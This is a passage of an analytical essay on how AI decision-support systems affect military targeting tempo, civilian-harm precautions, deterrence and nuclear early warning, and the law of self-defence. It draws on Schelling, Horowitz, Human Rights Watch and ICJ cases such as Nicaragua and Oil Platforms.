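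Numerical limits can also restrain a force. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a coalition strike at Hatra, Iraq, for which the threshold was zero, so any expected civilian casualty required higher approval. An official report found that the strike had violated the threshold. It is easier to establish that a strike exceeded a number than that its expected harm was "excessive". The 2009 instruction also requires the images behind an estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed, so a staff may have to stop and order a new image. The effect of a numerical limit on deliberation depends largely on whether reaching it triggers another check or ends the checking.

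Evidence from the 2003 Iraq war, which predates current AI, supports the three scholars' argument about time more than their argument about numbers. Human Rights Watch found that damage estimates had mostly worked well for targets planned in advance, some of them months before the war, and that most air strikes had done little harm to civilians. The main exception was a series of 50 hastily planned strikes on Iraqi leaders. A Defense Department source said that US Central Command had not made adequate damage estimates for all of them because it thought it lacked the time. None of the 50 killed its intended target. Four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians.

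The organisation complained that the calculation was missing or inadequate, which does not easily support a general critique of quantification. Haste also wasn't the only cause. US forces located some leaders by tracking their satellite phones, which was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres, often in a crowded neighbourhood. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find a more precise location or to call off the strike.

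### How much time an approver gets

A faster pace of strikes leaves less time to review each one. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. One person approving all of them without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. An approver with 14 minutes could read a summary, look at recent images and telephone an analyst to ask about the clinic, but one with 86 seconds could do little more than read the summary.

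At 10,000 strikes a day, the same ten approvers would again have only 86 seconds per strike, and the force would need 100 of them to restore the 14 minutes. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a recent campaign and hope to generate up to 1,000 an hour. Spending 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets an hour would require about 240 approvers working at any moment. A large military could staff this, particularly if software saved as many staff elsewhere as the 18th Airborne Corps reported, but it would have to choose to assign the people it saved to approving targets.

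The number of mistakes also grows with the number of strikes. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent, going from 1,000 strikes to 10,000 raises the number of mistaken strikes from ten to 100. To keep it at ten, the force would have to cut its error rate to 0.1 per cent. Not all mistaken strikes are unlawful, since a commander who took the required precautions may still make a reasonable mistake.

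A constant error rate is a simplification, because approvers with less time may catch fewer mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and that approvers with 14 minutes catch four-fifths of those mistakes, so 1 per cent get through. If approvers with 86 seconds catch only two-fifths, 3 per cent get through. If the number of proposed targets also rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of wrongful strikes rises from ten to 300. Better software could lower the error rate by proposing fewer bad targets. But a force that wants 10,000 targets may also have to go beyond those it knows best, and the evidence for the last thousand is likely to be weaker than for the first.

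Bo and Dorsey suggest that long lists of targets also lead to more strikes. They cite action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. They also cite press reports that Israel went from generating 50 targets a year to more than 100 a day with Gospel. An officer facing a queue of approved targets may find it harder to justify leaving one alone than attacking it.

This arithmetic, however, is mainly an argument against using speed to attack more targets. If a force would have carried out the same 10,000 strikes over ten weeks, carrying them out in a day causes no more mistakes if the error rate stays the same, though it leaves less time to notice and correct a mistake before the next strike. A defender of speed could add that an intense campaign may end sooner and spare civilians months of war.

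### Whether a force can plead its own tempo

Which checks are feasible depends partly on the time available, so a force that decides to strike 1,000 targets on the first day could argue that fuller checks weren't practicable at that pace. The legal dispute is whether this is a defence when the force chose the pace itself.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, argues that a force that creates its own time pressure may not cite it as a reason for skipping precautions. The briefing accepts that feasibility varies with the circumstances, including operational constraints, but calls the term "not infinitely elastic". In its view, if an attacker's choice of an AI-enabled method shortened the checks, the attacker must answer for them as though the time had been available.

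The ICRC's general position supports the same conclusion. If the law requires people to be able to make context-specific judgements about each attack, a tempo that prevents this is a problem, whoever set it. Woodcock and Dorsey also raise a longer-term concern. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would do, so if most commanders get used to approving strikes in 86 seconds, that pace may come to seem reasonable. The protection of civilians could then weaken without any state proposing to change the law.

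A reply can draw on *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), which concludes that a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The duty to verify targets allows military considerations to count because it requires only "feasible" precautions, whereas a state can't excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by saying that obeying the law would have been too burdensome. Additional checks can delay an operation, tie up analysts, expose the attacker's own troops or let a target escape. A stricter standard of proof also means that more real targets go undetected.

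Waiting can reduce the military advantage of an attack. Strikes on air defences, missile launchers and headquarters may achieve far more in the first few hours than over a month, because the enemy has no time to move them, and may save the lives of the aircrews who follow. In its briefing, the Joint Staff similarly told commanders to balance the risk to civilians against the mission and the threat to their own forces. Bo and Dorsey doubt that speed always brings a military advantage. They cite critics who say the popular model of deciding faster than the enemy suits combat between aircraft better than fighting in cities, where waiting often reveals more options. So a commander who justifies a decision by the need for speed has to show what speed gained in that operation.

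Three versions of the warehouse case show how much depends on this:

- The enemy will move the drones at dusk, and the clinic closes two hours later. Waiting for it to close would mean losing the target, and the enemy has set the deadline.
- The drones show no sign of moving, but headquarters wants to announce 1,000 strikes by midnight. Waiting would cost the force one strike on the day's total.
- The warehouse belongs to a surprise opening attack on many sites. The force chose the hour, but if it leaves the warehouse until the next day, the enemy will probably have dispersed the drones.

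Time pressure is a reasonable justification in the first case but a poor one in the second. The two positions differ on the third. Under a strict reading of Human Rights Watch's rule, a deadline that the force created does not count in the commander's favor. Under Wolf's test it counts to some extent, because the delay would create a real military disadvantage.

Part of Wolf's argument suggests a way to handle the third case. Wolf maintains that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, including the choice between a slower human-run method and a faster software-supported one. If so, a force must justify the fast method when it adopts it, rather than waiting until its approvers have 86 seconds left. For the opening attack, the planners would have to explain why they didn't check the warehouse in the preceding weeks, bring in more reviewers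 or leave out the most doubtful targets. If any of these steps was practicable, the rush on the day excuses very little.

This seems a better approach than either ignoring tempo or accepting it without question, but it leaves two difficulties. Wolf says that the balance between humanitarian benefit and military disadvantage need not be judged by the same standard as proportionality, but offers no other standard, so the approach keeps much of the vagueness of "excessive". Outsiders also rarely see the planning records that would show which alternatives a force considered. Even if a further check isn't feasible, the attack must still be directed at a military objective and must not be expected to cause excessive harm.

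### Harm that no single assessment weighs

The advantage of a high tempo usually belongs to the campaign as a whole, since bombing one warehouse quickly does little to keep an enemy off balance. If commanders may count that wider advantage, it seems consistent to count the civilian harm of the whole campaign too. But the proportionality rule applies to "an attack". Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared when they joined the Protocol that the advantage to be weighed is that of the attack considered as a whole. Their declarations let a commander count more than the advantage gained from a single bomb, but they don't require anyone to keep a running total of civilian deaths across a campaign.

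Even a large total of civilian deaths may be proportionate. If each of 1,000 strikes kills two civilians and brings an advantage that justifies those deaths, the combined advantage may justify all 2,000. The sum of the individual estimates is misleading when they leave out small risks or when one strike changes the effects of another. An expected 0.4 deaths can appear on a form as zero, but 1,000 such strikes can be expected to kill 400 people. Ten teams may each expect to put one clinic out of action and assume that its patients can go to the next one. Together they leave the city without any clinics, which none of the teams considered.

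Estimates of military advantage can have the same problem. If one team bombs the warehouse and another bombs the launch site that depends on it, each may credit its own strike with ending the drone attacks. Once the first strike has succeeded, the second gains much less and can justify less civilian harm. At a slow pace, the second team would probably learn the result of the first strike and revise its assessment, but when the strikes are minutes apart, it may have to decide without that information.

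The 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders show how commanders can misjudge proportionality when they don't learn the results of earlier strikes. Each strike offered a very large advantage if it succeeded, because killing Saddam Hussein might have shortened the war. But the expected advantage also depends on the chance of success, and after 30 failures staff should have lowered their estimate of that chance. If each strike had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of 50 failures in a row would have been about 0.5 per cent. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing damage was "broken" and couldn't keep up with the battlefield. The organisation concluded that the repeated failures should have led commanders to reassess the whole set of targets.

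The duty of constant care offers the best legal basis for such a review, because it covers military operations as a whole and not only each attack. Dorsey argues that staffs should assess the same kinds of harm before and after strikes and use the difference to correct later estimates, and that the duty to take precautions arguably requires this. If a staff predicted 100 deaths from 500 strikes and investigators found 400 deaths, its next estimates should rise sharply. Software could help by keeping totals for each district and warning a planner that a strike would close the last open clinic. But it can't count the dead, which may take investigators weeks at the bombed sites. A force that attacks 5,000 targets in 96 hours will therefore finish before it can learn much from the first hundred.

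## Whether speed strengthens or weakens deterrence

If a force can attack 5,000 targets in 96 hours, some opponents will decide that they can't win a war against it and will avoid one. Others may decide to strike first if they think war is coming, because they would have little left to strike with after the first few days. The dispute about speed and deterrence is mostly about which reaction is more likely, and from which opponents.

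Strategists worried about the second reaction long before AI. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

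Schelling then asked whether calm, calculating players would frighten each other into a war. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war that both start together at 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking against its own interests, through madness or a mistake, and both sides know these chances. As long as both chances stay below 50 per cent, neither side has a reason to attack, and worrying about the other's worries does not make an attack more likely. If either chance rises slightly above 50 per cent, both attack at once.

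The spiral of fear returns when leaders act out of anxiety rather than calculation, or when each side relies on a warning system that can be wrong. A side that fears an attack will set its system to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and does the same. AI matters because armed forces may use it in warning systems, and because it can shorten the war each side fears losing.

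Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, examined the problem of shorter wars in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk he gave, he focuses on how autonomous weapons may operate faster and may leave people with less control over choices in battle. Speed can do harm even when the weapons work as intended. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz returns to the argument, explaining that countries may fear losing so quickly that they will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

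### Denying an attacker quick success

Speed helps deterrence by denial most when the attacker hopes to win before anyone can respond. In a hypothetical case, an invasion fleet of 150 ships needs ten hours to cross a strait, and the defender has 20 targeting teams. If a team takes two hours to find, check and attack a ship, the defender can attack 100 ships before the landing. If software halves that time, the defender can attack all 150 with more than two hours to spare. An attacker who knows this may not sail. The defender also has less reason to bomb the ports during a crisis, since it can wait until the fleet sails.

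These figures leave out ammunition. If the defender has only 80 missiles, even the slower teams will fire them all before the landing, so faster teams add little.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on deterrence by denial. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on strategic stability, point out that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons but has effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet and kept Russia from winning air superiority, partly with drones it developed very quickly. They think the damage may make other potential aggressors hesitate. But Ukraine did not deter the invasion, and it built many of these weapons only after the war started. To be deterred, a future attacker would have to believe in such a defence before attacking. It is also hard to tell how much Ukraine owes to fast decisions and how much to cheap drones, Western weapons and intelligence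 from its allies.

Speed may also strengthen deterrence by punishment. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that faster and larger attacks make a threat more credible because they can do more damage and are harder to stop.

Better information might prevent some wars. A government may attack because it underestimates its opponent's strength or determination, and software that corrects the estimate removes that reason for war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that algorithms are likely to support deterrence to the extent that they reduce uncertainty, and that predictions of AI-driven escalation had rested mostly on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. This argument depends on the software being accurate. If a system underestimates an enemy with high confidence, it could lead a government to start a war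 that a doubtful analyst would have prevented.

In a nuclear crisis, the main benefit of AI-enabled speed is that software processes radar data faster, which gives leaders more time to decide. Horowitz describes this as recovering time lost to faster missiles. He thinks it could let leaders reason slowly instead of making snap judgements, and so reduce the pressure to launch in response to a false warning.

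### Fear of losing before anyone can decide

A government that expects a war to last months can put off any decision about nuclear weapons until it sees how the fighting goes. If it expects to lose its headquarters and most of its air force on the first day, it has to decide in advance. One option is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. Another is pre-delegation, which gives commanders in the field advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Both make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also make a nuclear war by mistake more likely.

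Horowitz also replies to this argument. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and most of their scenarios for using nuclear weapons begin with things going badly wrong, so a faster defeat might change little. The reply is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share radars, satellites or communications. A staff using AI to find the most valuable parts of an enemy's network might well rank a shared satellite near the top. Even if the attacker meant only to slow the enemy's tanks, the enemy might mistake an attack on that satellite for the start of a nuclear strike.

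Speed also leaves less time for signals. A threat has to come with reassurance that backing down will avoid the punishment, and Lonergan warns that this reassurance fails if the punishment comes too fast to halt. Suppose a government orders its ships to turn back at 10:00, but the order takes 20 minutes to reach them all. If the other side's software reports at 10:05 that the ships are still advancing, and missiles hit them at 10:10, the government is punished even though it gave in to the threat. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an opponent can count ships and missiles but can't easily see how quickly the other side's software will act or whether anyone can call it off.

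A correct warning can still arrive before anyone knows what it means. Dennis Phua's commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the example of China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Sensors could detect the ships and aircraft quickly, but governments still had to work out whether China was sending a political message, applying pressure or preparing for war. Phua worries that faster warnings will lead to faster precautions, because leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation. If a neighbour moves its own ships to be safe, China may take that as preparation for a fight, and both sides then have something new to interpret.

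Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can leaders reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it close off options before anyone understands the situation?

Calling in more analysts would do well on all four questions, while publicly promising to defend an ally would do badly on most. The questions are sensible, but some threats deter only because others can see them and backing out would hurt the government that made them. A government that always chose the quiet, reversible response might fail to deter its opponent.

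Some writers fear that a conflict could escalate fully before people can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) linked autonomous weapons to unstable crises and a higher risk of escalation. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) compared a possible "flash war" to the flash crashes caused by trading algorithms. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar. The comparison fits weapons that react to each other without human approval better than it fits decision support systems, where someone on each side still has to agree to every step, although approval given within seconds does little to slow escalation.

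### One alarm or two

Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, although an accident may prompt the decision. A meteor on a radar screen is harmless if leaders can wait to find out what it is. The danger therefore depends on how sure they have to be of an attack before striking first seems the better choice.

They can make two mistakes. Call the cost of striking when no attack was coming W, for a needless war. Call the extra loss from waiting when an attack really was coming D, because the enemy's weapons landed first. If the probability of an incoming attack is p, waiting risks an average loss of p × D and striking risks an average loss of (1 − p) × W. On this reasoning, leaders should strike first only if

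p > W / (W + D).

Schelling states the same rule as odds. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called the threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) wanted the United States to keep the Soviet Union's critical risk high, so that Soviet leaders would not strike unless they were very sure an American attack was coming.

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 80 for both sides. A secure side, whose submarines would survive a first strike, loses an extra 20 by waiting too long, so its threshold is 80/100, or 80 per cent. A vulnerable side, which would lose most of its missiles on the ground, loses an extra 120, so its threshold is 80/200, or 40 per cent.

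Suppose a warning system is used in crises where the chance of an attack is 1 per cent. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of crises without an attack. In 10,000 such crises there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. In the other 9,900 crises it would raise 99 false alarms. Half of all alarms would therefore be false, even though the system is "99 per cent accurate".

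When the probability of an attack is 50 per cent, the secure side waits and the vulnerable side strikes. A second check with the same accuracy would settle whether to strike for both sides, provided its errors are independent of the first system's. The probability would rise to 99 per cent if the second check also reported an attack and fall to 1 per cent if it did not.

| Illustrative values | Secure side | Vulnerable side |
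|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless war (W) | 80 | 80 |
| Extra loss if the enemy strikes first (D) | 20 | 120 |
| Threshold for striking | 80% | 40% |
| Better choice after one alarm | Wait | Strike |
| Average cost of mistakes after one alarm | 10 | 40 |
| Average cost of mistakes with a second check | 0.5 | 1 |

The second check saves the vulnerable side 39 points and the secure side 9.5, so the time it takes is worth about four times as much to the vulnerable side. With the check, the vulnerable side starts a needless war after one alarm in 200 instead of one in two. The secure side would wait after a single alarm even without the check. But a side whose missiles can't survive an attack is also likely to feel that it has no time for a second check.

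The threshold depends on leaders' values as well as their weapons. If leaders thought a needless nuclear war six times as bad, with W at 480, their threshold would be 80 per cent even in the vulnerable position. The rule also leaves out telephoning the other capital, which may be the best second check.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American missile attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Oko had shown only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that he would have expected a real first strike to involve many more, which the alarm didn't take into account. Horowitz fears that a force which trusted AI completely might cut some or all of its watch officers. Even if it kept them, automation bias could make them less likely to suspect an error.

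An alarm is more credible when political tension is already high. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, as it might be on a quiet day, an alarm from the same system raises it to only about 1 per cent. If leaders already think the chance is 10 per cent, one alarm raises it to 92 per cent, above even the secure side's threshold. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that weeks after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The same false alarm might have been harder to dismiss then.

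Two checks may also share a flaw. Say a satellite and a radar both send their data through the same AI model, and the radar check repeats 30 per cent of the satellite system's false alarms. The chance of attack after two alarms would then be 77 per cent instead of 99, and 77 per cent is below the secure side's threshold. Nobody can measure these error rates well, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train a detection model on simulated attacks, and it could score 99 per cent on those but do much worse on something that nobody thought to simulate.

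Evidence from an unrelated source is safer, even if it is crude. Trinkunas and Lin retell a story from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A bear at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alarm that spread to nearby bases. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had started. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

For a given warning system, an operator can catch more attacks only by accepting more false alarms, and a frightened government will accept them. Schelling showed that even a technical improvement could, in some cases, leave both sides with more false alarms, depending on how they adjusted their systems to it. He also concluded that a rich country might do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. If the vulnerable side gains the most from a second check, its opponent gains too,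 because the opponent is the likely victim of a mistaken attack.

### Hiding and finding nuclear forces

How much a country loses by waiting depends on how much of its force would survive a first strike. Mobile launchers and submarines keep that loss low, so AI that could track them would harm stability more than a mediocre warning system would. Horowitz describes how such tracking might work. Drones could watch a country's roads for long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence, quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report passing submarines.

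He then explains why it would be difficult. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at about the same time, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes after its last sighting could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres if it can leave the roads. Underwater drones have limited battery power, which faster AI would not fix, and they can't easily communicate. Watching even a few passages would take a great many sensors.

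The attack must also be almost perfect. With 100 launchers and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each launcher, that chance would be only 37 per cent. Any survivor might be able to destroy a city, which should deter a sane attacker. The defender may not be reassured, because it could still lose 95 of its 100 launchers and does not know how good the enemy's software is. Tracking that is not good enough to win a war can therefore still undermine stability, because the defender may disperse its launchers early, give commanders more authority or plan to launch on warning.

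Edward Geist, who wrote the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, expects AI to help the side that is hiding. In Lonergan's summary, AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", which would preserve nuclear deterrence. A country could use software to work out which features an enemy's image-recognition model uses to identify launchers, then build decoys with those features. If it adds 400 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 500 targets to be sure of destroying every launcher. Trinkunas and Lin also think defenders could feed false data to surveillance networks, and they mention the Hong Kong protesters who dazzled cameras with handheld lasers in 2019.

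Geist's argument is a good answer to predictions of a transparent battlefield, but deception also works on warning systems. Someone who can hide a launcher from sensors may also be able to fake a missile attack, and Horowitz lists such spoofing, by an enemy or a third party, among the risks of AI in early warning. Deception is therefore most useful to stability when it protects retaliatory forces, and most dangerous when it affects the sensors leaders rely on to decide whether to use those forces. The side using decoys also has to trust them, because it will feel as exposed as before if it suspects that the enemy has seen through them.

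### Who has reason to take risks with AI

Horowitz argues that the more confidence a nuclear power has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A country with secure submarines gains little from automating its response and would take on new risks. But a country that expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes of an attack may accept an unreliable automated system because it seems better than no response. Horowitz names North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, as countries that might be more tempted to automate.

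The alarm calculation supports this. Extra minutes are worth the most to the vulnerable side, so it has the strongest motive to buy software meant to provide them, even without testing it properly. Horowitz adds that most armed forces want their weapons to work and to remain under their control, which should make them cautious. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it agreed with China that humans should control them.

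Russia fits the theory less neatly. It has a large nuclear arsenal, with submarines and mobile launchers, yet in 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz argues that Russia considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike is only one of several causes. The form of government may also matter, since an autocrat who does not trust his officers may like a system that needs fewer of them to carry out an order. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test these claims, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear forces.

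Even in the United States, which has secure submarines, some have called for more automation. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the country might need to develop "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. If an enemy believes that a quick strike on Washington would prevent retaliation, a machine that retaliates regardless removes the incentive to strike. The argument against such a machine is that it might fail and nobody could correct its mistake.

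During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a similar system without AI, called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. According to most, it would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff. If it received no answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

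Perimeter could have made a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on a single warning. In the terms used above, it lowered D and raised the threshold. But safety then depended on the system recognising an attack correctly, and on silence from the General Staff meaning that its officers were dead. CSIS warns that a state attacking its rival's information networks might blind the rival and set off such a "dead hand". Fast AI-assisted targeting makes it easier to hit many communications sites at once, which would produce that silence. And if the enemy doesn't know that the system exists, its owner takes on this risk without gaining any deterrent benefit.

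Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much, and he considers this early period the riskiest for AI in nuclear forces. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, which is also risky. In 1995 Russian leaders had to decide whether a scientific rocket launched from Norway was an attack. Suppose a future warning system correctly identified such a rocket within a minute, but leaders ignored it because they remembered its past errors. They would lose the time that the software was meant to give them. With experience, trust should come closer to what the system can do, though gaining that experience through nuclear crises could be dangerous.

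If one side's vulnerability is the problem, weapons that are harder to destroy could help, as could faster warning. Ellsberg preferred weapons that would survive an attack without adding much to the ability to strike first, such as missiles on submarines. He criticised a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one, but they would have made an American first strike more frightening. A fast targeting network that depends on a few exposed satellites and data centres could have the same fault today.

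Trinkunas and Lin raise the possibility that the United States could give up its fixed, land-based missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft. It could then confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating, instead of deciding within minutes of a warning. This would give leaders more time than any software that reads radar faster, provided that the submarines stay hidden. Schelling made a similar comparison in 1960. Spending on warning and spending on survival both protect the ability to retaliate, but leaders who rely on warning must still choose between the risk of launching on a false alarm and the risk of waiting too long. Forces that do not need warning to survive also calm the other side, which knows that its opponent can wait.

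An opponent can count submarines and watch a country dismantle its missile silos, but it can't see whether a government will use faster warning to check an alarm or to launch sooner. Schelling saw this as an obstacle to any agreement on less sensitive warning systems, because so much depends on how long leaders will wait to be sure, and no inspector can verify that in advance.

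## How proportionality limits a fast response in self-defence

A threat to punish an attacker deters best when the attacker expects the response to be certain and quick. But a state that carries out the threat needs a legal justification, and usually the only one available is self-defence. The state has to show that an armed attack occurred, that its response struck the party responsible, and that it used no more force than it needed to stop the attack. Governments can use software to establish some of these facts in seconds, but they have taken weeks to establish others.

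The purpose of a response also affects whether it is lawful. Roscini (2026) writes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that a state may use force to repel an attack, but not to punish the attacker or to deter others in general. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein took the broader view that a state may strike back after an attack has ended to deter another one. Even on Roscini's stricter view, a lawful response may deter as a side effect. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is also unlawful if using it would be. Missile defences avoid most of these problems because they deter by denial and only repel the attack.

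### Armed attack, necessity and imminence

The Court set out the main conditions in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua*. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations and a naval base. It said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels received aid from Nicaragua. The Court held that only a use of force of serious scale and effects counts as an armed attack, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not. The United States rejects this threshold and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. A claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea later also applied a threshold, finding that a border clash between small infantry units did not qualify even if soldiers died. Anyone programming an automatic response would have to choose between these views in advance.

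Necessity means that the state has no reasonable alternative to force. The state doesn't have to try diplomacy that would clearly fail, and while an attack is under way, lawyers almost always presume that peaceful measures won't stop it. In *Nicaragua*, the US measures failed this test partly because they began several months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A shorter delay is usually acceptable. Roscini explains that a state may take time to identify the attacker, move its forces or attempt a settlement. So a government that spends three days on these steps keeps its right to respond, as long as the attack is continuing or it can reasonably expect more attacks.

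Imminence concerns force used before an attack. The usual standard comes from Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, who wrote in 1841 about the British destruction of an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. He required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers accept self-defence before an attack if it meets this standard, while others hold that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires the attack to have begun. A missile in flight meets both standards, because the attack begins at launch.

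Some scholars have suggested relaxing the imminence standard if AI can predict attacks earlier than people can. Roscini objects that a forecast gives only the probability of an attack, and that a state with more warning has more time to settle the dispute peacefully.

Such forecasts may also be unreliable. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018), an early study of the subject, points out that few armed attacks have occurred since 1945 and that they differ greatly, which leaves little training data. Governments also bluff. In the 1990s Iraq moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border, and a model trained on the 1990 invasion might have classified this as the start of another. Deeks and her co-authors want forecasting systems to show the evidence behind their estimates, such as satellite images of troop movements, so that leaders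 can see what is missing.

### How much force is proportionate

Lawyers read proportionality in self-defence in two ways. On the quantitative reading, they compare the scale of the response with the scale of the attack. On the functional reading, which most scholars prefer, they compare the response with what the state needs to do to stop the attack. If an attacker seizes a port with 200 soldiers and no casualties, the defender may need 2,000 soldiers to retake it, and that response could be unlawful on the quantitative reading even if nothing smaller would work. Scale still matters on the functional reading, since a response many times larger than the attack suggests that the state wanted to punish the attacker.

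The Court relied on scale in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the US flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. Four days later the United States attacked more platforms, as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

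The International Court of Justice (2003) found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile, and that the evidence on who laid the mine was inconclusive. It also found too little evidence of military activity on the platforms. It assessed the second set of platform attacks as part of the whole operation, which it considered disproportionate to a mine that had sunk no ship and killed nobody. The Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which makes it hard for a state to plead a reasonable mistake.

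The United States had days to collect evidence in both incidents but could not convince the Court who was responsible. More computing power might not have helped, because the missing evidence concerned who had laid a mine some time before a ship struck it. One of the judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the Court in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) for not stating the standard of proof it required. A developer therefore can't look up whether a system should require 80 or 99 per cent confidence in the attacker's identity before recommending a response.

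### Three responses to one missile

Suppose a missile from a neighbouring country will hit a naval base in five minutes. The defender could shoot it down, strike the launcher, or carry out a prepared plan to bomb 40 of the neighbour's air and missile bases. Each of these responses requires the defender to know more than the one before.

To shoot down a missile, a defence system has to establish that the object is a weapon and where it will land. Radar and software can calculate the path in seconds, and systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx already do. The defender needn't know who fired, because destroying the missile doesn't require an attack on anyone's territory. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, Kleczkowska (2023) considers these systems indisputably legal because they react to an attack that has begun.

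That conclusion depends on identifying the target correctly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working with the ship's computerised Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down. Leys (2020) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that such an honest mistake does not make the shot lawful self-defence. An automatic system is therefore easier to justify against small, fast rockets than in airspace shared with passenger aircraft.

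**Striking the launcher.** Radar can often trace a missile back to its launch point before it lands. Some weapons can also find certain targets by themselves. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. But the defender can't tell from the location whether the launch was deliberate or serious enough to be an armed attack, or who controls the launcher. If an armed group fired from the neighbour's territory, the response should in principle hit the group and not the neighbour's own forces and infrastructure. The rule of proportionality in attack also applies, so the defender has to check for civilians nearby.

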